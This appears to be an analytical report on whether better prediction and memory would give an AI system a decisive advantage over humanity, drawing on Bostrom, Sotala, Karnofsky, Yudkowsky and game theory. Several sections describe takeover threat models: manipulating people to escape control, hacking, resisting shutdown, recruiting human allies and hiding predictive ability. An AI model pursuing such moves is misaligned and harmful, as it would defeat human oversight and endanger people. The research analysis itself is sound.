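# Would superior prediction and memory give an AI system a decisive advantage over people?

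## What would count as a decisive advantage?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much a machine could achieve by cognitive ability alone. Some argue that a system with a complete memory, faster reasoning and better foresight than any person would win every serious contest with people, much as chess programs now win at chess. Others reply that the world is too unpredictable for this, that extra thinking brings diminishing returns, and that power depends more on resources and cooperation than on cleverness. The disagreement matters in practice because several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on the geopolitics of AI, notes this aim.

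The dispute is hard to follow partly because "advantage" covers very different things. A chess player who wins eleven games out of twenty has an advantage over the opponent, and so does an army facing a village. Showing that an AI system would have the first kind of advantage does not show that it would have the second.

### Prediction, memory and speed

Prediction is the ability to estimate what will happen, including what other people will do. A goalkeeper who can tell from the run-up which way a penalty will go is better at it than one who guesses. Memory is the ability to store information and find it again when it matters. In a dispute over a deposit, a tenant who can produce the landlord's message from three years ago is in a better position than one who only remembers that there was a message. Speed of reasoning is how quickly someone gets from information to a conclusion. If two people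 want the same second-hand car, the one who works out in a minute that the price is fair can agree to buy it while the other is still calculating.

These abilities often go together, since a good record of the past usually improves a forecast and a fast reasoner can consider more possibilities before a deadline. But someone can have one without another. The tenant with the perfect archive may have no idea how the landlord will react to it, and the fast car buyer may still be wrong. One reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagined an AI system and a human competing to improve a strategy for high-frequency trading. The reader listed the machine's likely gains separately: it could hold more in mind at once, evaluate outcomes faster and revise its strategy faster. Another reader objected that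 the realistic opponent would be a human who already works with a narrower AI. The size of an advantage therefore depends on the opponent as well as on the machine.

### From an edge to world domination

From here on, a contest is a situation in which two or more parties want different outcomes and each party's result depends on what the others do. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he separated games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance. In a game of strategy, each player's best course of action depends on what the others do, and each player knows that the others are reasoning in the same way. Weightlifting is mostly a game of skill, roulette is a game of chance, and wage negotiations and wars are games of strategy.

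An edge is a better than even chance of winning a contest, or a better average result, against a given opponent. A decisive advantage is an edge so large that the opponent cannot prevent the outcome with the means it has, even if it responds as well as possible. In chess, a player with a king and a rook against a lone king can force checkmate from all but a few unusual positions, so a club player who has learned the method will beat even the world champion. This matters for arguments about intelligence because the advantage comes from the position and doesn't depend on who is the better player.

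The strongest version of the idea is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which also lists the "cognitive superpowers" that might let a machine gain one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". (The paper uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) *Demonstrating Restraint* adds a condition about time, requiring that the holder be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

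Showing that an AI system could be very dangerous does not by itself show that it could dominate people. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, introduced a weaker notion, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning one that might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more. He points out that whoever controls the arsenal of a nuclear power could already start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. Such a person could do enormous harm and still be unable to rule the world afterwards.

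All of these notions depend on how strong the opposition is. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Sotala makes a similar point about biological weapons, where how capable an attacker must be to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. So no fixed score on a test of forecasting or recall could mark the point at which an advantage becomes decisive.

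It also matters who would hold the advantage. In Bostrom's and Sotala's scenarios, it can be the AI system itself. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, it is the state or company that controls the system and uses it to take control over others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought with the same focus, whose adherents expect advanced AI to produce new weapons, possibly including cyberattacks that completely disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Much of the military literature thus compares people who have AI with people who lack it, and evidence from that comparison applies only partly to AI against people.

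Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that losing a race to build powerful AI is much less frightening if the AI gives no decisive advantage, because the winner cannot dominate the other nations, at least not all of them together, and they may eventually catch up.

Even with hindsight, people disagree about which advantages were decisive. One reader of *Superintelligence 7* suggested the American atomic monopoly after 1945. The United States could have struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs, built more while the Soviet Union was off balance, and gone on to dominate the world. Another reader doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Neither could settle the matter, but they were right to focus on what the weaker side could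 still have done.

### Opposed interests and mixed interests

Game theory, the mathematical study of contests, describes each one by its players, the strategies open to each player, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. A zero-sum game is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Schelling illustrates it with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are travelling on separate trains. Neither can reach the other, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. Holmes wins if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one. With illustrative numbers, Holmes's payoff first, the game looks like this:

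| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Holmes stays on** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so whatever Moriarty gains, Holmes loses. If Moriarty can predict Holmes, he wins every time, unless Holmes defends himself by choosing at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

A mixed-motive game is a contest in which the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Schelling makes one out of the same story by changing the prizes. Now both men gain if they get off at the same station and neither gains otherwise, but Holmes prefers one station and Moriarty the other:

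| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes stays on** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In this version, the payoffs total 3 in two of the cells and 0 in the others. If Moriarty can predict Holmes, both are better off than if they miss each other. Who gets the 2 and who gets the 1 may depend on commitment, the ability to bind oneself to an action in a way the other side can see and believe.

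Schelling thought that most conflicts mix opposed and shared interests, and that even in war, pure conflict would arise only if the war were one of complete extermination. He therefore took "winning" to mean doing well by one's own values, not doing better than the adversary. He observed that a successful strike may be one that never takes place. The idea is easy to miss. In a later preface, Schelling recalls that John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told him he had not understood that a conflict could be inherently non-zero-sum until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*.

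The contest to build powerful AI shows how much beating a rival can differ from doing well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game, to describe how advocates of racing see the contest. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this as a description of the real situation, but the example shows why not every contest should be judged by who came out ahead.

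### How the kind of contest changes the value of an edge

Suppose one side wins 60% of single rounds against a certain opponent. In a single round it still loses 40% of the time, and nobody would call that decisive. Now let the two play a best-of-101 match, in which the first to win 51 rounds takes everything, and suppose that no round affects any other. The chance that the stronger side wins the match is the chance that it would win at least 51 rounds if all 101 were played:

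P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), summed over k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick which k rounds it wins. The answer is about 98%. The reason is that luck tends to cancel out over many rounds while the edge keeps adding up. On average the stronger side would win 60.6 rounds out of 101, and the typical deviation from that average (the standard deviation) is only about 4.9 rounds, so it has to be unlucky by roughly two standard deviations to lose. Smaller edges need longer matches:

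| Length of match | Wins 51% of rounds | Wins 55% of rounds | Wins 60% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| Best of 11 | 53% | 63% | 75% |
| Best of 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| Best of 1,001 | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A government that decides once whether to go to war is at the top of this table, and a trading firm that makes thousands of small bets a day is near the bottom. The calculation assumes that the opponent learns nothing along the way, which is unlikely if they have just lost thirty rounds.

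More rounds can also hurt the stronger side if it has to win every one. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a state that wants a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power must first reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. If such a state had to destroy a hundred missiles and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all.

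Resources matter in a similar way. Consider a player who wins 60% of rounds and bets one chip per round against an opponent whose supply never runs out. If the player starts with one chip, it will go broke two times in three, usually early on. If it starts with ten, the chance of ruin falls below 2%, because it can usually survive a run of bad luck long enough for the same skill to count.

When the rules of a contest are open rather than fixed, a decisive advantage has to hold against moves that nobody has listed in advance. A chess player who is losing cannot add a piece to the board, but a company that is losing a price war can sue, merge with a third firm or lobby for a tariff, and it may not think of some of its options until it is desperate. The stronger side may also find new moves.

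Finally, an AI system may face one opponent or a whole society. Schelling describes an experiment by O. K. Moore and M. I. Berkowitz in which two teams of three people played a zero-sum game. Teammates had identical interests, so their only problem with each other was coordination. But they could talk only by telephone, and all six telephones were on one line, so the other team heard everything they said. The teams were not allowed to agree on codes beforehand. A society that faces an AI system has far more members, and so more resources and ideas, but its members must still find a way to act together, perhaps while the AI system listens. There might also be several AI systems. Sotala considers two, each of which could achieve a decisive advantage if it prepared for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even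 with a slim chance of success.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and how intelligent a system would have to be to gain one. It also raises the possibility that a system could gain one through extreme persuasiveness instead of physical attack, cyberattack or economic strength. There may be no general answer, because so much depends on the number of rounds, the rules, the resources and the opposition. But researchers can investigate the narrower question of which of these conditions would make an edge in prediction and memory decisive.

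## Why think that better prediction and memory would let an AI win?

The case that an AI system would win rests on several claims, which different writers defend in different places. Put together at their strongest, they run as follows:

1. Human recall, speed of thought and foresight are far below what physics allows.
2. AI systems can exceed people in all three by a wide margin.
3. These abilities transfer. A system that has them can become better than people at whatever matters in a conflict, such as science, persuasion and military planning.
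4. In a contest, being better at those things gives control over the outcome.
5. People could not close the gap before the AI system had made use of it.

If all five claims hold, the AI system has a decisive advantage. But they are separate, and someone can accept that machines will think faster than people and still doubt that this brings control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a short reconstruction of that book's central argument, combines most of them in a single premise, "Superpower", which is that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human mind) has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth under its control, including people. Better prediction and memory are cognitive means, so the argument still has to explain where the physical means come from.

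### How much room is there above human ability?

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) gives the most detailed answer, starting from research on human experts. In the psychologist Gary Klein's account, experienced firefighters seldom weigh up options. They recognise a typical garage fire and know at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, they run a mental simulation. A firefighter who has to lift someone out of an awkward spot will imagine attaching the harness in different places and check whether any of them would put dangerous force on the body. Sotala concludes that expertise has two parts, pattern recognition and mental simulation, and argues that AI could improve on both.

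According to Klein, people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps from one state to the next, probably because people can hold so little in mind at once. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he had not allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive plants. An AI system could add that factor and many more. Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, although Sotala expects that combining very different kinds of knowledge in one simulation will take considerably more computing power.

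An AI system could also research several parts of a question at once and pool the results. Human forecasters do better in teams for a similar reason, but each member has to read much of the same material, and members can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read.

As an example of pattern recognition, Sotala cites software that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. He also compares learning speeds, noting that AlphaGo had trained for perhaps a year when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Lee had been a professional since 1995. Sotala thinks even a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed could matter a great deal, especially in situations that are new to people.

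Sotala argues that the limit on intelligence is unlikely to lie just above the human level, because the constraints on human brains have little to do with how useful intelligence is. The birth canal limits the size of the head, brain cells need a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and a larger brain has to spend more of its volume on wiring. It would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at the same point where these constraints limit the brain. The benefits seem to continue throughout the human range. In a long study of exceptionally talented young people, all from roughly the top 1% in ability, 7.5% of the highest quarter later earned patents, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 1% of the general population.

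This makes it likely that there is room for improvement above the human level, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement would be in foresight. Sotala's best evidence on foresight concerns superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate forecasting records. They predicted events 300 days ahead better than others in the same tournament predicted events 100 days ahead. He takes this as a sign that modest improvements in simulation bring large gains. But he thinks the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. If so, they may have been better at judging which factors mattered, and a larger memory would not automatically give a machine that skill.

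Sotala accepts that no AI system could plan for every contingency in advance, because chaos and accumulating error limit long-range prediction. He expects an AI system to win by adapting faster than its opponents. In most games, good players beat novices even though they can't work out a winning sequence of moves from the start.

### From prediction to power

In a short essay called *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. His later book of the same name describes six "cognitive superpowers" that could turn intelligence into control. *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of Grace's reading group, summarises them:

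| Superpower | What an AI system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

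Better prediction would help most directly with strategizing and social manipulation, since both depend on knowing how people will react. Better memory would help with all six.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require an AI system to start with every ability on the list, because some of them can produce others. A system that is very good at AI research could build its own social skills. One participant in the reading group added that a system that could hack or trade well could acquire money, then use it, along with ordinary human persuasiveness, to get human researchers to improve it. An AI system is supposed to get physical means in the same way, by buying, stealing or inventing them, or by persuading people to hand them over.

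Bostrom, however, calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so a system that persuades better than any single person would not qualify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* goes further and defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. It is hardly surprising that such an AI would win, but it is an open question whether better prediction and memory would be enough to produce one.

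Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of that institute, gives the best-known argument that better prediction and memory would let an AI win in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He imagines an observer watching early humans on the savanna, who have no armour, claws or venom and whose fingers are too weak to break a tree. The observer would find it absurd that they could melt metal, let alone alter DNA. Humans did both, and Yudkowsky credits the same general ability that they used to cure smallpox and cultivate wheat. He uses this example to answer people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money. He argues that human intelligence produced both guns and money, and that charisma comes from the brain too.

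The essay is a convincing argument against the idea that intelligence means being good at exams. It is weaker evidence about a contest between one AI system and a society, because going from the savanna to gene editing took the whole human species many thousands of years.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made the link between prediction and control more explicit in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their 2025 book. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering, which means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. Good predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but two equally skilled generals can steer towards opposite results.

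Prediction alone doesn't win contests, as one of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows. The stock market forecasts short-term share prices better than almost any individual, but it pursues no goal and controls nothing. They argue, however, that very good prediction requires some steering. Someone who wants a better theory of physics, for example, has to plan experiments, obtain equipment and change the plan if the magnets turn out to be too weak.

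### The chess argument

Critics often ask exactly how an AI system would defeat humanity. The standard answer is that nobody needs to know how to predict that it would. Yudkowsky explained why in *Belief in Intelligence*, using the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example.

Suppose an amateur plays Kasparov. The amateur can't predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could reliably do that could play as well as he does. But the amateur knows that Kasparov is trying to reach checkmate and is much better at finding moves that lead there. The amateur can therefore confidently predict that Kasparov will checkmate him, without knowing which moves Kasparov will use. So being unable to say how a stronger player will win is no evidence that the stronger player will lose.

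Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply this to the whole human race. They expect superintelligent systems to defeat people as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players. In chess the gap is enormous. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish at about 3,700 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, against a human record of 2,882. The scale converts a difference of D points into an expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½:

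E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a difference of 818 points, this gives about 0.99. The same essay points out that Stockfish does not understand every position better than every human. It wins anyway, and an AI system might similarly defeat people without surpassing them at everything.

The argument is sound for chess, but it relies on features of chess that many real contests lack.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that Stockfish reaches checkmate whatever the human does, "short of turning Stockfish off". That exception hardly matters in a chess tournament, where the rules are fixed. In a conflict between people and an AI system, turning the system off is one of the most obvious moves, and the system would have to prevent it. The lack of fixed rules could also help the AI system, which might find moves that no person had thought of.

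**Equal starting forces.** In chess, both players begin with sixteen pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only in games with equal starting forces. How far skill can make up for missing pieces, or for missing armies, is a separate question.

In a game like chess, both players see the whole board, but a general doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are, and a negotiator doesn't know the other side's lowest acceptable price. A better predictor may guess these things well, but no amount of calculation guarantees a correct guess.

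We also have less evidence beforehand about an AI system than about Kasparov. His opponent can be confident of losing because he has a long record of winning at chess, whereas no AI system has a record of winning conflicts with humanity. The chess argument answers the demand for a detailed scenario, but it only assumes that the AI system is the stronger player.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Unlike chess, the comparison with other apes is supposed to show greater intelligence bringing control in the real world, where there are no fixed rules. *Primate Memory* (Matsuzawa, 2021) reports that humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor between five and seven million years ago and that their DNA differs by 1.2%. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, a flattened human cortex would cover four sheets of typing paper, and a chimpanzee's would cover one. This fairly small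 biological difference has left humans in control of the chimpanzees' future. Bostrom makes the same point about gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. An AI system might differ from us by much more than we differ from apes, so our future would depend on it.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that brains had already grown a great deal before humans appeared, and that this earlier, larger increase brought no comparable power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't run their lives.

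A second reply is that much of the gap comes from culture. Bostrom's own explanation, as the reading group paraphrased it, was that slightly better mental faculties made people better at passing on what they had learned. One participant asked why the result should be credited to general intelligence, when improvements in storing and communicating information might explain it more directly. Another observed that people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours, yet their capabilities were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. A third disagreed, because early humans had already spread across the planet and chimpanzees never did. The answer was that stone tools, clothing and fire had been enough for that. But people learn to make clothing from each other, so even this early success depended partly on culture.

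The cultural explanation weakens the argument that a cleverer individual mind brings power, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless. If humans became powerful by getting better at storing, retrieving and sharing knowledge, a machine that is much better at those things might become powerful too. This version of the analogy treats memory as more important than cleverness, so it is closer to this report's question than the usual version.

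The problem with comparing people to chimpanzees is that people could learn from much of what an AI system discovered if they got access to it. Humans already have writing, universities and computers, while chimpanzees can't read human books or copy human tools from a manual. One participant also suspected that better cultural transmission was approaching diminishing returns. Gaining libraries may have been a much larger step than going from libraries to perfect recall.

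### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He briefly repeats the argument from superpowers, then sets it aside and assumes that AI systems are only about as capable as a person who works remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power needed to train the first one could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

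The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky considers the objection that people could simply switch off the servers. He replies that the AI systems could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or appear to work for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. Once they had territory safe from shutdown, they could build up military equipment there.

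This argument depends on enough hardware, copies that can do most human work, and above all coordination among the copies, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. It doesn't depend on better prediction or memory, so evidence that long-range forecasting is impossible, or that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns, would barely weaken it. It is also partly consistent with the sceptics' view that power rests on resources, since his AI systems win by coming to outnumber people and command more resources. A real AI system could have this advantage as well as better prediction and memory, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

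### Where the dispute turns

Machines can store more than a person and calculate faster, so the disagreement about raw ability is mainly about foresight. Sotala quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks, until more computing power no longer helps. Sotala thinks people are probably not close to that limit in politics and war. If they are, an AI system has little to gain from better prediction in those areas.

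The claim that ability turns into control is harder to test, partly because some definitions of intelligence assume it. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* asked how Yudkowsky would distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also describe how well someone can achieve their goals. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Few people believe that. Stalin had an army, a party and a police force, and anyone who claims that an AI system would win has to explain how it would get the equivalent. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

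Sotala considers a takeover within days or weeks plausible because he found no practical lower bound on how long it would take, but that doesn't show it would be quick. He also sets aside what other AI tools people would have by then, some of which could help them detect and resist a hostile system. A commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* judged a takeover about three times less likely if people have three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it becomes clearly superintelligent.

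## What does game theory say a better predictor or a better memory can gain?

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the simplest contest in which prediction matters. Two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, one player (the matcher) wins 1 from the other, and if they differ, the matcher loses 1. The payoffs are the same as in the first game between Holmes and Moriarty, with Moriarty as the matcher.

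A matcher who predicts the other penny correctly 60% of the time gains, on average per round,

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

which comes to about 20 over a hundred rounds. Now suppose the other player stops choosing and tosses the penny instead. Any prediction is then right half the time, and the average gain falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. A better predictor would do no better, because the player's habits, mood and past choices no longer affect the penny.

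A player who randomizes with a biased coin is partly protected. If the player shows heads with probability p and the matcher knows p, the matcher does best by always guessing the likelier side, and gains |2p − 1| per round on average. The gain is 0.2 when p is 60% and 0.02 when p is 51%.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many strategies offers protection of this kind. Let a_ij be what the first player wins when the first player chooses strategy i and the second chooses strategy j, and let x_i and y_j be the probabilities with which they choose them. Then there is a number v, the value of the game, for which

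max over x of (min over y of Σ x_i y_j a_ij) = min over y of (max over x of Σ x_i y_j a_ij) = v

This is the minimax theorem. It means that the first player has a mixed strategy that wins at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player has one that holds the first player's average down to v. Both can publish their probabilities and lose nothing by it, provided that nobody can foresee the draw itself. (A computer's pseudorandom numbers give no protection against an opponent who knows the program and the number it started from.)

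In matching pennies v is zero, but other games favor one player. In one such game, a guard can watch only one of two warehouses each night, and a thief who picks the unwatched one takes 3 from the large warehouse or 1 from the small one. A guard who always watches the large warehouse loses 1 a night to any thief who has noticed. The guard does best by choosing at random each night, with a ¾ chance of watching the large warehouse. The thief then averages 3 × ¼ = 0.75 a night at the large warehouse and 1 × ¾ = 0.75 at the small one, so studying the guard won't raise that figure. The guard still loses 0.75 a night, and only more resources, such as a second guard, would bring the loss to zero.

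Playing safe also means giving up possible gains. Someone who chooses by tossing a fair coin in matching pennies wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who shows heads every time. To profit from an opponent's habits, a player has to respond to them, and the opponent may then learn the pattern in those responses.

### The guessing machines at Bell Labs

In practice people seldom toss coins, and they are bad at imitating coin tosses. In Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), William Poundstone gives the example that five tails in a row makes people suspect something is wrong with the coin. The chance of this is 1 in 32 from any given starting point, so a hundred tosses should contain about three such runs, counting overlaps. People who find long runs suspicious will tend to leave them out of a made-up sequence, and an opponent can use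 that. Poundstone argues that people can be predicted better than chance even when they are trying to be random, and that more data improves the predictions.

Two engineers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built machines that did this in the 1950s. David Hagelbarger built the first. In his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, he suggests that a computer able to adjust to a changing environment might be useful to an industry with many customers whose needs changed. As a step in that direction, he had used telephone relays to build a machine that played matching pennies against people.

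*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how SEER worked. SEER distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or changed it, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation it kept a counter, which went up by one when repeating would have won and down by one when changing would have won. The counter stayed between −3 and +3, so old evidence soon dropped out. SEER also recorded whether it had won on the last two occasions in that situation. It followed the counter if it had won both, followed it with odds of three to one if it had won one, and chose at random if it had lost both.

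Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, from the human player's side, and for each one it stored only whether the player had repeated their choice or switched on the last two occasions. Suppose a player wins with heads, repeats it and loses. If the player had switched the last two times this happened, the machine predicted another switch, and if the player had switched once and repeated once, it chose at random. Its whole record of the opponent took up sixteen bits, two for each situation.

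LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes a memo in which Shannon remarked that the machine was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's way of playing than to von Neumann's. In one of Poe's stories, a schoolboy wins marbles by judging how clever each opponent is and guessing what someone that clever would do next. Von Neumann's approach would have been to choose at random, as if by tossing a coin. Both machines did choose at random when they had no basis for a prediction, which limited how much an opponent could exploit them.

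The colleagues at Bell Labs argued about which machine was better, and eventually someone built a third machine to connect the two and keep score. Over several thousand games, Hagelbarger reported, the small one won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues programmed both machines and got nearly the same result. They also wrote a predictor of their own that searches the whole history of the game for earlier stretches resembling the last few plays. It beat both. These are average scores over ten simulated games:

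| Match | After 100 plays | After 200 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's machine against SEER | 55.8–44.2 | 112.8–87.2 |
| New predictor against SEER | 54.6–45.4 | 112.6–87.4 |
| New predictor against Shannon's machine | 57.3–42.7 | 113.7–86.3 |

A lead of 112.8 to 87.2 is worth about 0.13 per play, a real but modest edge that took time to show. SEER was still ahead of Shannon's machine in three of the ten games after 50 plays, and in none after 100. The new predictor won by finding patterns in machines built to find patterns, which also illustrates the danger of exploiting them.

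There is less evidence about how the machines perform against people. Breazu and colleagues report that their predictor usually beat the few people they tried it on, but they didn't publish the scores because they considered the games too few and too dependent on the person. Duane Bailey, who wrote an online version of Shannon's machine, warns visitors that they will find it hard to keep its success rate down. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) describes a more recent program that also models how people reason about each other and updates the model during the game. None of these methods helps against a player who chooses by tossing a coin.

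### When foresight is a handicap

In matching pennies, the worst that can happen to a good predictor is that the skill becomes useless. In a mixed-motive game the predictor can end up worse off than without it. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each would like the other to swerve, and neither wants to crash. If 4 stands for a driver's best outcome and 1 for the worst, with the predictor's payoff first, the game is:

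| | Human swerves | Human goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Predictor goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the predictor foresees the human's choice perfectly and then does whatever is best for itself, and the human knows this. If the human swerves, the predictor will go straight, and the human gets 2. If the human goes straight, the predictor will swerve, because it gets 2 by swerving and only 1 by crashing, and the human gets 4. So the human goes straight and the predictor has to give way.

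The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings*, a book that applies game theory to encounters between a person and a godlike opponent. There are 78 different games in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four outcomes without ties. According to Brams's chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the paradox can occur in six of them. He also describes games in which both players would prefer another outcome to the one they get, but cannot reach it if one player is omniscient and the other knows it.

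*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a discussion of decision theory, reaches the same conclusion. One player defects, reasoning that the predictor will cooperate in response to defection and defect in response to cooperation. The predictor foresees this and cooperates. This game is Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so knowing the other player's move in advance would not help.

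Foresight doesn't always hurt the predictor, but even when it helps, it can help the other player more. In the second Holmes and Moriarty game, both men want to get off at the same station, but they prefer different ones. If neither can predict the other and both choose at random with equilibrium probabilities (those at which neither could gain by changing his own), they often miss each other and average ⅔ each. If Moriarty can predict Holmes, and Holmes knows it, Holmes goes to the station he prefers and Moriarty follows him, so Holmes gets 2 and Moriarty gets 1.

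The same comparison gives a different result in Chicken. If we treat the rankings in the table as amounts, two drivers who can't predict each other and randomise in equilibrium get 2.5 each on average. If one driver can predict a human opponent perfectly, the predictor gets 2 and the human gets 4.

Foresight also prevents some mistakes. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) discusses a "paradox of altruism", in which players who all try to do what is best for the others leave everyone worse off. Two friends might each go to the other's favourite restaurant and dine alone. An omniscient player would avoid this because she would know where her friend was going.

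### How the predictor can escape

The human's strategy in Chicken relies on the predictor being accurate. Let a be the probability that it predicts correctly, and suppose that it always acts on its prediction. With the payoffs above, a human who goes straight gets

4a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 3a

on average, and a human who swerves gets

2a + 3(1 − a) = 3 − a

With these payoffs, which make a crash only slightly worse than swerving, going straight is better whenever a is above 50%. If a crash is instead worth −100 to the human, going straight yields 4a − 100(1 − a), which beats swerving only when a is above about 98%. People would therefore have to be very confident in an AI system's foresight to exploit it safely in a dangerous confrontation, and an AI system could make this harder by hiding how well it predicts.

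The predictor can also escape this disadvantage by committing first. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to take it into account. The human in Chicken gains by being, in effect, already committed when the predictor responds. If the predictor can bind itself first to going straight, and the human sees and believes this, the human must choose between swerving for 2 and going straight for 1. The human swerves, and the predictor gets 4.

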